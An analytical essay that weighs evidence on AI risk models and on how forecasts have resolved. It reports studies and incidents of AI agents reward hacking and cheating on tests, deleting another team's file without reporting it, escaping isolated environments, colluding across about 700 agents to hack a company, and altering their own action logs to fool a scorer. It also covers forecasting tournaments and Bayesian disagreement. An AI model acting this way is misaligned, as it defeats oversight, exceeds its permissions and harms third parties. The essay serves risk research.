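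These results fit the worsening-fault model, but the trend over training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the trend. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because the documents might have failed to change its beliefs. The method also can't show why a model tries to please its grader. Some models might seek high scores for their own sake, while others might seek them to avoid retraining and protect some other aim. Only the second motive fits Bostrom's account.

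Researchers have also begun to work out why training might have this effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organizations, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, will favor strategies that work in many settings, such as reward-seeking. Working out what the grader rewards helps on almost every task, whereas a trick for passing one kind of coding test helps only on that kind. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough.

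This prediction should worry developers, because varied training is also how they make models generally capable. Researchers could test it by training some copies of a model on a few kinds of task and others on many, with equal computing power, then comparing how strongly each copy sides with its grader.

### Why trends are better evidence than incidents

Many proposed indicators of misalignment are based on whether some event will happen at all, as several of the 2023 forecasting questions were. But AI agents now do so much work that almost any kind of misbehavior will happen somewhere.

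The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test for reward hacking, which means cheating to get a good result instead of doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

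OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But in a thousand independent runs at these rates, Astra would have a 99.97% chance of cheating at least once, and Flash would be practically certain to. A report that a system cheated at least once over that many runs is therefore almost no evidence of whether it cheats rarely or often.

A rate is more informative, and the most useful evidence is how the rate changes between model generations on the same test. Two other tests allow this kind of comparison. In the first, by Palisade Research, models had to win at chess against a program they couldn't beat, and some tampered with the game (Ward, 2026, *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*). In the second, AISI gives agents cybersecurity tasks and counts any attempt to take a shortcut outside the rules as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model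 the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports the rates over 475 runs of each model.

| Test | Older model | Newer models | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Palisade Research) | o1-preview: 36% | o3: 88% | Up |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | GPT-5.4: 14.1% | GPT-5.5: 11.4%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6% | Flat |
| Ordinary agent tasks (Gray Swan) | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% | Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6%; Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0% | Down |

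The three tests in this table use different tasks and definitions, and the models in the last row are from a different company, so the table doesn't establish that cheating rose in 2025, leveled off and then fell as developers got it under control. Flash models are Google's lighter line, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with newer training. The differences among the OpenAI models in AISI's test could easily be due to chance.

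Measured cheating rates also depend on how carefully auditors look. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, notes that the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs it checked from one cybersecurity benchmark. Kouremetis audited 1,518 runs by 22 models and found that 37.1% of passes under ordinary instructions involved cheating. The two figures count different things, and a trend that combined them would partly reflect how carefully each auditor looked.

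Differences between developers are clearer. The seven models that cheated least in Gray Swan's test all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make some of the most capable models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI also concluded that training techniques, "and not just raw capability", have a large effect on cheating. This evidence counts against the simplest version of the worsening-fault model, in which capability alone makes AI systems cheat and the strongest models should therefore cheat most.

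Developers have also had some success in training models to behave better. OpenAI trained a model in realistic situations, rewarding traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and the model improved on a range of alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results with one open model. The improvement extended to kinds of situations the model had not trained on, as the correctable-fault model of AI risk predicts. The improvement was much weaker in other models, perhaps because the training data was not good enough for them or because newer models had less room to improve.

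Simple instructions seem to be a less reliable fix. In Kouremetis's study, instructions that told models not to cheat, listed forbidden actions, and warned them that they would fail cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under some of the anti-cheating instructions. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web toward probing the systems that ran the test, so measuring only web searches would have overstated how well the instructions worked.

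Low cheating rates can't rule out hidden failure, because the hidden-failure model also predicts them. Cawley (2026) makes the case for worrying about small cheats in the headline of an article on the Gray Swan results, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. That inference is reasonable, but people who expect hidden failure reject the opposite one, from honesty on small tasks to safety when the stakes are high. To address their worry, Gray Swan or AISI would have to publish separate cheating rates for each generation of models, one for runs in which the model's reasoning or internal activity suggests that it suspects a test and one for the remaining runs. A growing gap between the two rates would favor the hidden-failure model.

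Counts of real-world incidents are even weaker evidence. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 unverified user reports of misbehaving agents and rates 79% of them as negligible or minor. Nobody knows how many runs were uneventful, so an increase in reports could just mean more users.

### Consistent aims or random errors

An AI system needs a fairly stable aim to be dangerous in the way Bostrom describes. If its mistakes push toward a different outcome each time, they may cause accidents but are unlikely to add up to a takeover.

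Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent AI mistakes are. They asked each model the same question at least 30 times. Error is bias when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer and variance when its answers vary. The researchers call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety.

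The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors became, even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Model size had mixed effects. In one family of open models, larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as random or more random. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

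This is evidence against both the worsening-fault and hidden-failure models, but error-incoherence can mislead because it measures a share of total error. Suppose an AI model's total error falls from 10 units, half of them bias, to 2 units, a quarter of them bias. Its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, even though it makes far fewer errors of both kinds. The AI models tested are also more than a year old. The experiment should be repeated on newer ones, which can complete much longer tasks and so must keep many steps directed at one result.

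Hägele and colleagues raise the most important limit themselves, which is that training had aimed the models at roughly the right target in their tasks. The researchers worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error would come to dominate, because more capable models would pursue the wrong target more reliably. Reward-seeking is an error of this kind. The late o3 checkpoint was not behaving randomly when it broke its promise 87% of the time under one belief and 9% under the other.

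### One incident, two readings

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had found a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

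*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, had got out of supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. In August, a British safety evaluation found agents from both companies taking unauthorized actions online, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

One reading of the July attack is that the agents were too persistent. METR found that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their actions, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. On this reading, the agents wanted a good score and ignored every limit in their way, much as the promise-breaking o3 checkpoint did on a smaller scale.

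The same acts can also look like an early form of power-seeking. The agents gained access they weren't supposed to have, worked together against the limits on them and tried to hide what they had done. Some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the group. This is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score.

The two readings overlap, because instrumental convergence could lead even an agent whose only goal is a good score to seek power. Long-term risk depends on whether agents would seek power beyond what their current task rewards.

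The number of agents involved is weaker evidence of a shared aim because the agents were reading one another's messages. If 700 of 1,200 isolated agents had each decided to attack the same company, their behavior would have been very consistent in Hägele and colleagues' sense. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how such contact affects cheating. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% did so even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem (70%, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record). In July, a few agents may have had the idea of attacking the company, and the rest may have copied them.

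Vaid's results are also a problem for the correctable-fault model, because catching and rejecting a cheat may not be enough if other agents have already seen it. Developers would need to control what agents learn from one another as well as what each one does.

OpenAI could learn more by rerunning the July test in a secure copy of the environment:

- **Run each agent alone.** If few of them try to break out, copying explains much of the attack.
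- **Convince agents that the scorer ignores how they reach an answer.** If they lose interest in altering their records, they were probably doing it for the score.
- **Let agents finish the task, then leave further access within reach.** An agent that only wanted a good score has no reason to take it.

The last of these would best distinguish power-seeking from excessive persistence. Suppose agents would have a 50% chance of continuing to gather access after finishing their task if they were seeking power, and a 5% chance if they were merely too persistent. An observer who started at even odds would then put the probability of power-seeking at 91% if the agents continued and about 34% if they stopped. However, agents might stop because they recognized the rerun as a test, so the probability after seeing them stop would be higher than 34%.

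The attack also bears on the dispute between the *AI 2027* writers and Kapoor and Narayanan about whether other controls can contain misaligned AI. In the joint essay in Asterisk, the *AI 2027* writers agree that such controls help with weaker systems but expect the controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman. In July, OpenAI's barriers failed against agents that were far from superhuman. Kapoor and Narayanan's confidence in control will be hard to defend if more capable agents keep getting through even after companies strengthen their barriers. If breaches instead become rarer as agents grow more capable, the *AI 2027* writers will have to explain why the barriers are holding and at what capability level they still expect them to fail.

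## What the predictions that have come due show

The oldest checkable forecasts come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which asked 172 questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, including four about how well AI would do on particular tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in September 2025, gives the probability each group of forecasters had assigned to what happened.

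| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

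Both groups underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters underestimated it more. If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios would give odds of about 65 to one in favor of the experts' view of AI progress. But a single cause, such as language models learning to reason sooner than people expected, could explain all four. In that case, together they provide little more evidence than one result with a ratio between two and four.

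The experts' lead on AI disappears when the other questions are included, partly because experts overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Expecting every technology to advance quickly would have made a forecaster more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

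Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and the two rules work well on those.

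The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their forecasts of long-run dangers, including AI. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the more accurate participants were not noticeably more skeptical. Superforecasters were also no more accurate than the experts on the resolved questions. Both results weaken the common skeptical argument that superforecasters' skill makes their much lower forecast of extinction from AI more believable than the experts'.

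A null result from 38 mixed questions can't show that accuracy and beliefs about risk are unrelated, though. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and skepticism about AI risk is 0.3, but 30% of the variation in participants' scores reflects skill and the rest is luck. Researchers should then expect to measure a correlation of 0.3 × √0.3, or about 0.16. With 169 participants, chance alone can move a correlation by 0.15 in either direction, so a study of this size would often fail to detect the relationship. Most of the questions also had nothing to do with AI, and someone who can forecast the price of hydrogen may have no special insight into what goals AI systems will have.

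### Why an error about speed may not be an error about risk

The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is roughly the chance that very capable AI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it arrives. In the institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median skeptic's final forecast of catastrophe was 0.12%, and the median skeptic gave very capable AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. Someone who held both views would put the chance of catastrophe given such AI at 0.12% divided by 0.9, or about 0.13%. If the AI arrived tomorrow, that person would need to raise their forecast only from 0.12% to 0.13%, even if they had expected it decades later.

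To reach 1%, they would have to become more than seven times as worried about what the AI would do. An early arrival might worry them somewhat more, because it leaves less time for alignment research and new laws, but that is a separate argument that a skeptic could reject.

Other skeptics relied more on timing. One told Rosenberg and colleagues that their own view "would be substantially different" if the question were about the 22nd century or later. This skeptic expected very capable AI to arrive late, then take time to become misaligned, and then take a long time to kill everyone. If each of those steps could now start decades earlier, this person's forecast for 2100 should rise even without new evidence about AI systems' aims.

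*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts also disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and less because they disagree about the pace of AI progress. If the same is true of disagreement about catastrophe, even a perfect record of predicting benchmark results would settle only a small part of the dispute.

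### The 2023 questions so far

The participants in the 2023 project also left a list of questions due by 2030. A question can resolve as yes before then if the event happens, but "not met" in this table means only that the event has not happened yet.

| Condition | Concerned | Skeptics | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is responsible for solving a famous open mathematics problem | 10% | 20% | Met |
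| AI reliably writes more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | Unclear |
| METR or a similar group concludes that AI can plan its own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 1% | Not met |
| "Evidence of misalignment": METR itself reaches that conclusion | 40% | 1% | Not met |
| Developers try to disable or destroy an expensive AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | Unclear |
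| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 | 25% | 10% | Not met |
| AI forecasts more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | Unclear |

The mathematics question listed the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved problems from David Hilbert's 1900 list, and the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. AI would count as responsible if researchers at Open Philanthropy judged that people had found the key pieces of a solution by prompting an AI system.

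In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. A strict panel might hesitate to count that solution. But in November Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list, so it would be hard to argue that the condition hasn't been met.

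Very few people expected this so soon. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd's own forecast was a 7% chance by December 2027. *Wave 2* (2025) of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked 277 experts about an easier version, in which AI only had to help substantially with a Millennium problem.

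Yet the 2023 participants had rated the mathematics question almost useless for judging risk. Its value of information (VOI) was zero for the median skeptic and 0.29% of the maximum for the median concerned participant. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 20% if the answer turned out to be yes and 23.75% if it was no. The skeptics' median was 0.12% if yes and 0.10% if no. Both groups gave these ratings three years before the event, so neither was playing it down in hindsight.

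The skeptics had also thought a yes was twice as likely as the concerned group did, so an observer who started with even odds between the two groups' views should move to 33% for the concerned view and 67% for the skeptical one. As with the coding question, that shift means little because the groups were small and made their forecasts quickly.

Whether AI can reliably write long programs without bugs is harder to settle. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. That is more than 50 times the length in the question. But a successful rewrite can still contain bugs, and one success doesn't show that AI is reliable.

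The answer to the METR question is yes only if there is a published conclusion that leading models have all three abilities in an uncontrolled setting or a close simulation of one. METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did not conclude that models can replicate themselves and avoid being switched off. Participants also made ten-minute forecasts on a version of the question with the label "Evidence of misalignment", which is misleading because the question is about what AI can do, not what it aims to do. Plenty of evidence of misalignment has appeared since 2023, but none of it would make the answer yes.

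The absence of a finding so far is weak evidence for the skeptics. Suppose each group had spread its probability evenly over the period from May 2023 to the end of 2030. The concerned group would then have given an 88% chance of no finding by December 2026, and the skeptics 99.5%. An observer who started at 50% on each view would now put the concerned view at 47%. The shift would be smaller if the concerned group had expected the finding late in the period.

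The power-seeking question requires an AI system that cost at least $10 million to develop to take one of several listed actions, which include hacking on its own initiative, and its developers to then try to disable or destroy it. The July attack meets the first condition. Whether the second is met depends on whether stopping a group of agents counts as disabling the system or the developer must retire the underlying model. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes OpenAI holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, but a company can decline to release a model without disabling it.

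This ambiguity matters more than the mathematics result. A yes would favor the concerned group by a likelihood ratio of six, moving an observer from even odds to 86% in that group's favor. A no in 2030 would move the same observer to 42%. The question doesn't specify who judges the outcome, so two people could see the same events and reach conclusions that differ by that much.

The question about economic growth can't be settled until 2030, but the 4% target is getting harder to reach. If growth averaged 2.5% a year from 2024 through 2026, it would have to average about 5.1% a year from 2027 through 2030 to bring the average for the whole period up to 4%. The median participant in each group said the answer would not change their forecast of catastrophe.

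AI forecasters have come close to meeting the last condition in the table. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the institute's ForecastBench test. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. A year earlier the gap was about 20 points. Matching people in 2026 is not enough to meet the condition, because the 2023 question requires AI to be more accurate than the human team on a standard set of 100 questions in 2030.

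The easier questions about capability, on mathematics, growth and forecasting skill, have so far been answered, but they had little or no value of information (VOI) for the median participant in either group. The METR question, about danger, is more informative but still open. Rosenberg and colleagues expected its answer to remove about 5% of the disagreement between a typical concerned participant and a typical skeptic.

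### What both camps expected

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* published a joint essay in November 2025, and some of its forecasts for 2027 to 2029 already look settled or out of date.

Both camps thought AI might match or beat human experts on the main benchmarks, perhaps including ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle environment in it, while the leading models scored under 1%. Zvi Mowshowitz's November posts *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* give the latest scores. With the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

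The essay forecast a single system that nobody had to tune for each task, so the standard scores are probably the fairer check. Based on those scores, the benchmark forecast looks likely to come true on time or early. But the two camps only called the outcome "possible", and nobody can score that forecast because a failure would not have proved it wrong.

They were more definite about discovery, writing that in early 2029 "AIs will not be able to independently discover new science." The Navier–Stokes solution came more than two years before that date. In October 2026 OpenAI also posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company withdrew three of them over a sign error.

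The forecast has failed if mathematics counts as science and AI counts as working independently when people choose the problem and AI does the rest. Someone could defend the forecast by requiring AI to choose its own questions or run physical experiments. The essay doesn't specify which meaning applies, so the fairest judgment is that the forecast has failed for mathematics and remains open for the experimental sciences.

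Even a clearly failed prediction would not favor either camp if both had been equally confident in it. Suppose both camps' models gave AI discovery by 2026 a 10% chance, and it happened. The likelihood ratio would be one, so an observer's odds between the two models would not change. The observer should give more weight to any other model that assigned the event a higher probability. If a third model gave it 50%, and all three started with a probability of one third, the third would rise to 71% and the other two would fall to 14% each.

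Equal confidence matters because two camps can make the same yes-or-no forecast while assigning very different probabilities. If the *AI 2027* writers, who barely accepted the essay's picture of 2029, had given some event a 45% chance and Kapoor and Narayanan had given it 5%, both camps would have predicted that it wouldn't happen. If it then happened, the evidence would still favor *AI 2027* by nine to one. The essay would have been a better test if it had included probabilities.

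The two camps also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but they no longer do. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI would surpass human AI researchers during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed it down. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of that year. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive now distinguish the models, which they didn't a year earlier, and the result is due in about 12 months.

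*AI 2027* has held up fairly well on speed. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd finds no large effects on economic output or employment so far, as both camps expected at this stage.

### Whether people changed their minds as they said they would

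VOI depends on people's predictions of how they would update, so the most useful check would be whether they updated as predicted. The best data on actual updating come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the monthly survey that Murphy and colleagues describe. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panelists answered the same question about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040.

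The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that the same panelists gave at two different times. Panelists answered on the Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
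| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17, without organized debate. In the XPT, months of debate had produced almost no convergence. About 74% of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one level of their first answer, but one level separates electricity from agriculture, so some may have changed their minds considerably.

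The two groups now also agree closely about timing. Both gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These are forecasts of the panel's opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute revised the report behind its *Introducing LEAP* after readers noticed that the report had misdescribed a question of this type.

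None of this shows that the groups have converged on risk. A person can put AI at level 10 because they expect it to cure most diseases or to kill everyone. The survey also came before the autumn's mathematics results.

Even after updating, panelists underestimated the speed of AI progress. The same survey asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, already close to both forecasts. Todd had forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. Forecasters who update fully should miss in both directions over time, so a run of misses in one direction suggests that they update too little.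 However, these measures all depend on the same underlying progress, so the misses are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be.

Individuals have changed their minds in both directions. Before writing *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) saw a good case for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant AI succeeding at half of eight-hour software tasks by August. Progress was only about 50% faster than the historical rate, which counted against that case.

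The *AI 2027* forecast dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AI was handling longer coding tasks sooner than expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a slight change in August. The large change in November followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

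Their model treats that kind of evidence as decisive, so the update is consistent with their earlier views. By contrast, Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings but then argued that they concern only the automation of AI research, while most people with long timelines doubt the next step, from automated research to superintelligence.

The closest thing to a direct test is Paul Christiano's prediction that an Olympiad gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 50%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months, and wants a pause in development. This shift is in the direction he predicted, but 16 months of other evidence came between the gold medal and these statements, so nobody can tell how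 much of the change the medal caused.

Christiano's change of mind also affects one of the 2023 questions. The concerned group's most informative question due by 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano, would say that their probability of AI catastrophe had halved. Christiano appears to have become more worried, so for the answer to be yes, three of the other four would now have to say theirs had halved. If the answer is no, the concerned group's median forecast would rise to about 32%. The skeptics' median would stay at 0.10% either way.

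The institute could question the 22 participants again now that the mathematics question has an answer, but the result would be hard to interpret. The median concerned participant expected to be at 20% if AI solved a famous problem. That figure is an average over all the circumstances in which that might happen, including ones where no agents had hacked other companies. Someone who is at 35% today may have correctly predicted their response to the mathematics and then reacted to the hacking.

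A fair test would need many events, with forecasts made just before and just after each one. LEAP already surveys the same people every month, so it could ask how a result due in the next few weeks would change their forecast of catastrophe, then ask for the forecast again once the result was known. AI forecasters could make these conditional forecasts far more cheaply, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasting among the tasks they have yet to show they can do well.

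## Why the same evidence leaves observers apart

Frequent surveys could show whether people update as they said they would, but not why two people who saw the same events still disagree. The two may have started with very different views, interpreted the events differently, protected their models from failed predictions, or followed the people around them. Each of these affects people's forecasts differently, so researchers can sometimes tell the causes apart.

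### Distant starting points

Suppose a skeptic gives AI catastrophe a 0.12% chance and a concerned observer gives it 20%. They agree that each of several independent events is four times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each event that occurs multiplies both people's odds by four.

| Events seen | Skeptic | Concerned observer | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
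| 0 | 0.12% | 20% | 20 |
| 1 | 0.48% | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | 1.9% | 80% | 78 |
| 3 | 7.1% | 94% | 87 |
| 4 | 24% | 98% | 75 |
| 6 | 83% | 99.9% | 17 |
| 8 | 98.7% | 99.99% | 1 |

The concerned observer's odds start at about 208 times the skeptic's, and that ratio stays the same after every event. The gap in log-odds therefore stays at 5.3, the natural logarithm of 208. Four events multiply each observer's odds by 256, so after the fourth event the skeptic is slightly more worried than the concerned observer was at the start.

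Forecasters' responses to evidence are more fairly compared in log-odds than in percentage points. After two events, the skeptic's forecast has moved by less than two points and the other person's by 60, but the shifts in log-odds may be equal. If they are, the two people interpret the evidence in the same way, and enough of it will bring their forecasts together. With AI, though, there may not be enough strong, independent warnings before a catastrophe.

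In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, skeptics and concerned participants clearly disagreed about what a pair of escalating AI disasters would mean, as well as about the initial odds of catastrophe. The disasters would multiply the median skeptic's odds by about 13, while the median concerned participant, after an hour's thought, expected them to lower theirs. Medians give only a rough comparison.

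### When the meaning of the evidence is uncertain

*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that two people who see the same evidence can disagree forever if they are even slightly unsure how informative it is. The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that anyone who gives the true hypothesis some chance of being right will eventually learn that it is true, provided the evidence is informative, so two people who watch the same evidence for long enough should agree. His argument assumes that they know how informative the evidence is.

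One of their examples can be adapted to AI. Ann and Ben watch an endless series of safety tests, each of which either raises an alarm or doesn't. Ann gives a one-third chance that AI is dangerous, and Ben gives two-thirds. Ann is 99% sure that the alarm rate will be within one percentage point of 70% if AI is dangerous and of 30% if it is safe. Ben is equally sure, with the same margin, that the rates will be 75% and 25%. Each leaves a 1% chance that the tests are uninformative, in which case any alarm rate is as likely with safe AI as with dangerous AI.

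If the long-run rate turns out to be 70%, Ann becomes almost certain that AI is dangerous. Ben can't attribute the difference from 75% to chance, because the series is endless, so he decides that the tests are uninformative and his estimate stays at two-thirds. If the rate is 75%, Ben becomes almost certain and Ann's estimate stays at one-third. If it is 50%, neither changes their estimate. Whatever the rate, their final estimates differ by at least one-third. Before the tests begin, each expects to learn the truth and expects the other not to.

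Whether a small doubt has this effect depends on how quickly the probability a person assigns to an alarm rate falls as the rate gets further from the one they expect. In the main case that Acemoglu and colleagues study, agreement survives if the probability falls as fast as it does in a bell curve, but can fail if it falls much more slowly. They also show that two people's beliefs can stay close for a long time and then separate as finer details of the evidence begin to matter, so a period of agreement doesn't guarantee that a dispute is over.

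Their paper also explains why evidence can become less convincing as more of the same kind accumulates. Finding nuclear residue at three sites in a country suggests a secret weapons program, but finding it at every site suggests a faulty detector. Similarly, an auditor who finds cheating in every AI model may wonder whether the audit counts too many things as cheating.

Ann and Ben come to agree about how often the next test will raise an alarm, but they continue to disagree about what an alarm means. The groups in the 2022 forecasting tournament similarly agreed about many events before 2030 but disagreed about extinction by 2100. The theorem can't show that they disagreed for the same reason, since it concerns endless data and forecasters have had only a few dozen results. But researchers could look for the cause directly by asking people, before a test, how likely it is to be uninformative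 and which results would make them distrust it.

### When opposite updates are reasonable

The same event can also shift two people's beliefs in opposite directions. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while the other thinks Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is.

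The researchers show that if background factors affect the evidence only through the hypothesis, two coherent people who agree on the likelihoods must update in the same direction. If another factor, such as who is playing white, also affects the evidence, and the two people hold different beliefs about it, they can move apart or toward each other. In their simulations with randomly chosen probabilities, people moved apart in about 5% to 12% of cases.

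AI safety tests are a possible example. Suppose two observers agree that an AI system without dangerous aims has a 50% chance of a flawless test record, because it makes honest mistakes. A system with dangerous aims has a 90% chance if it can recognize tests, because it will behave well during them, and a 10% chance if it can't. One observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the system has dangerous aims and is 90% sure that it can recognize tests. The other thinks there is a 5% chance that it has dangerous aims and is 90% sure that it can't recognize tests.

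The system then produces a flawless record. The first observer's forecast rises from 20% to 29% and the second's falls from 5% to under 2%, although both follow Bayes' rule with the same likelihoods. If researchers then proved that the system recognizes tests, the forecasts would rise to 31% and about 9%, both higher than at the start. To reduce the disagreement, researchers should study whether AI recognizes tests, because more flawless records would widen it.

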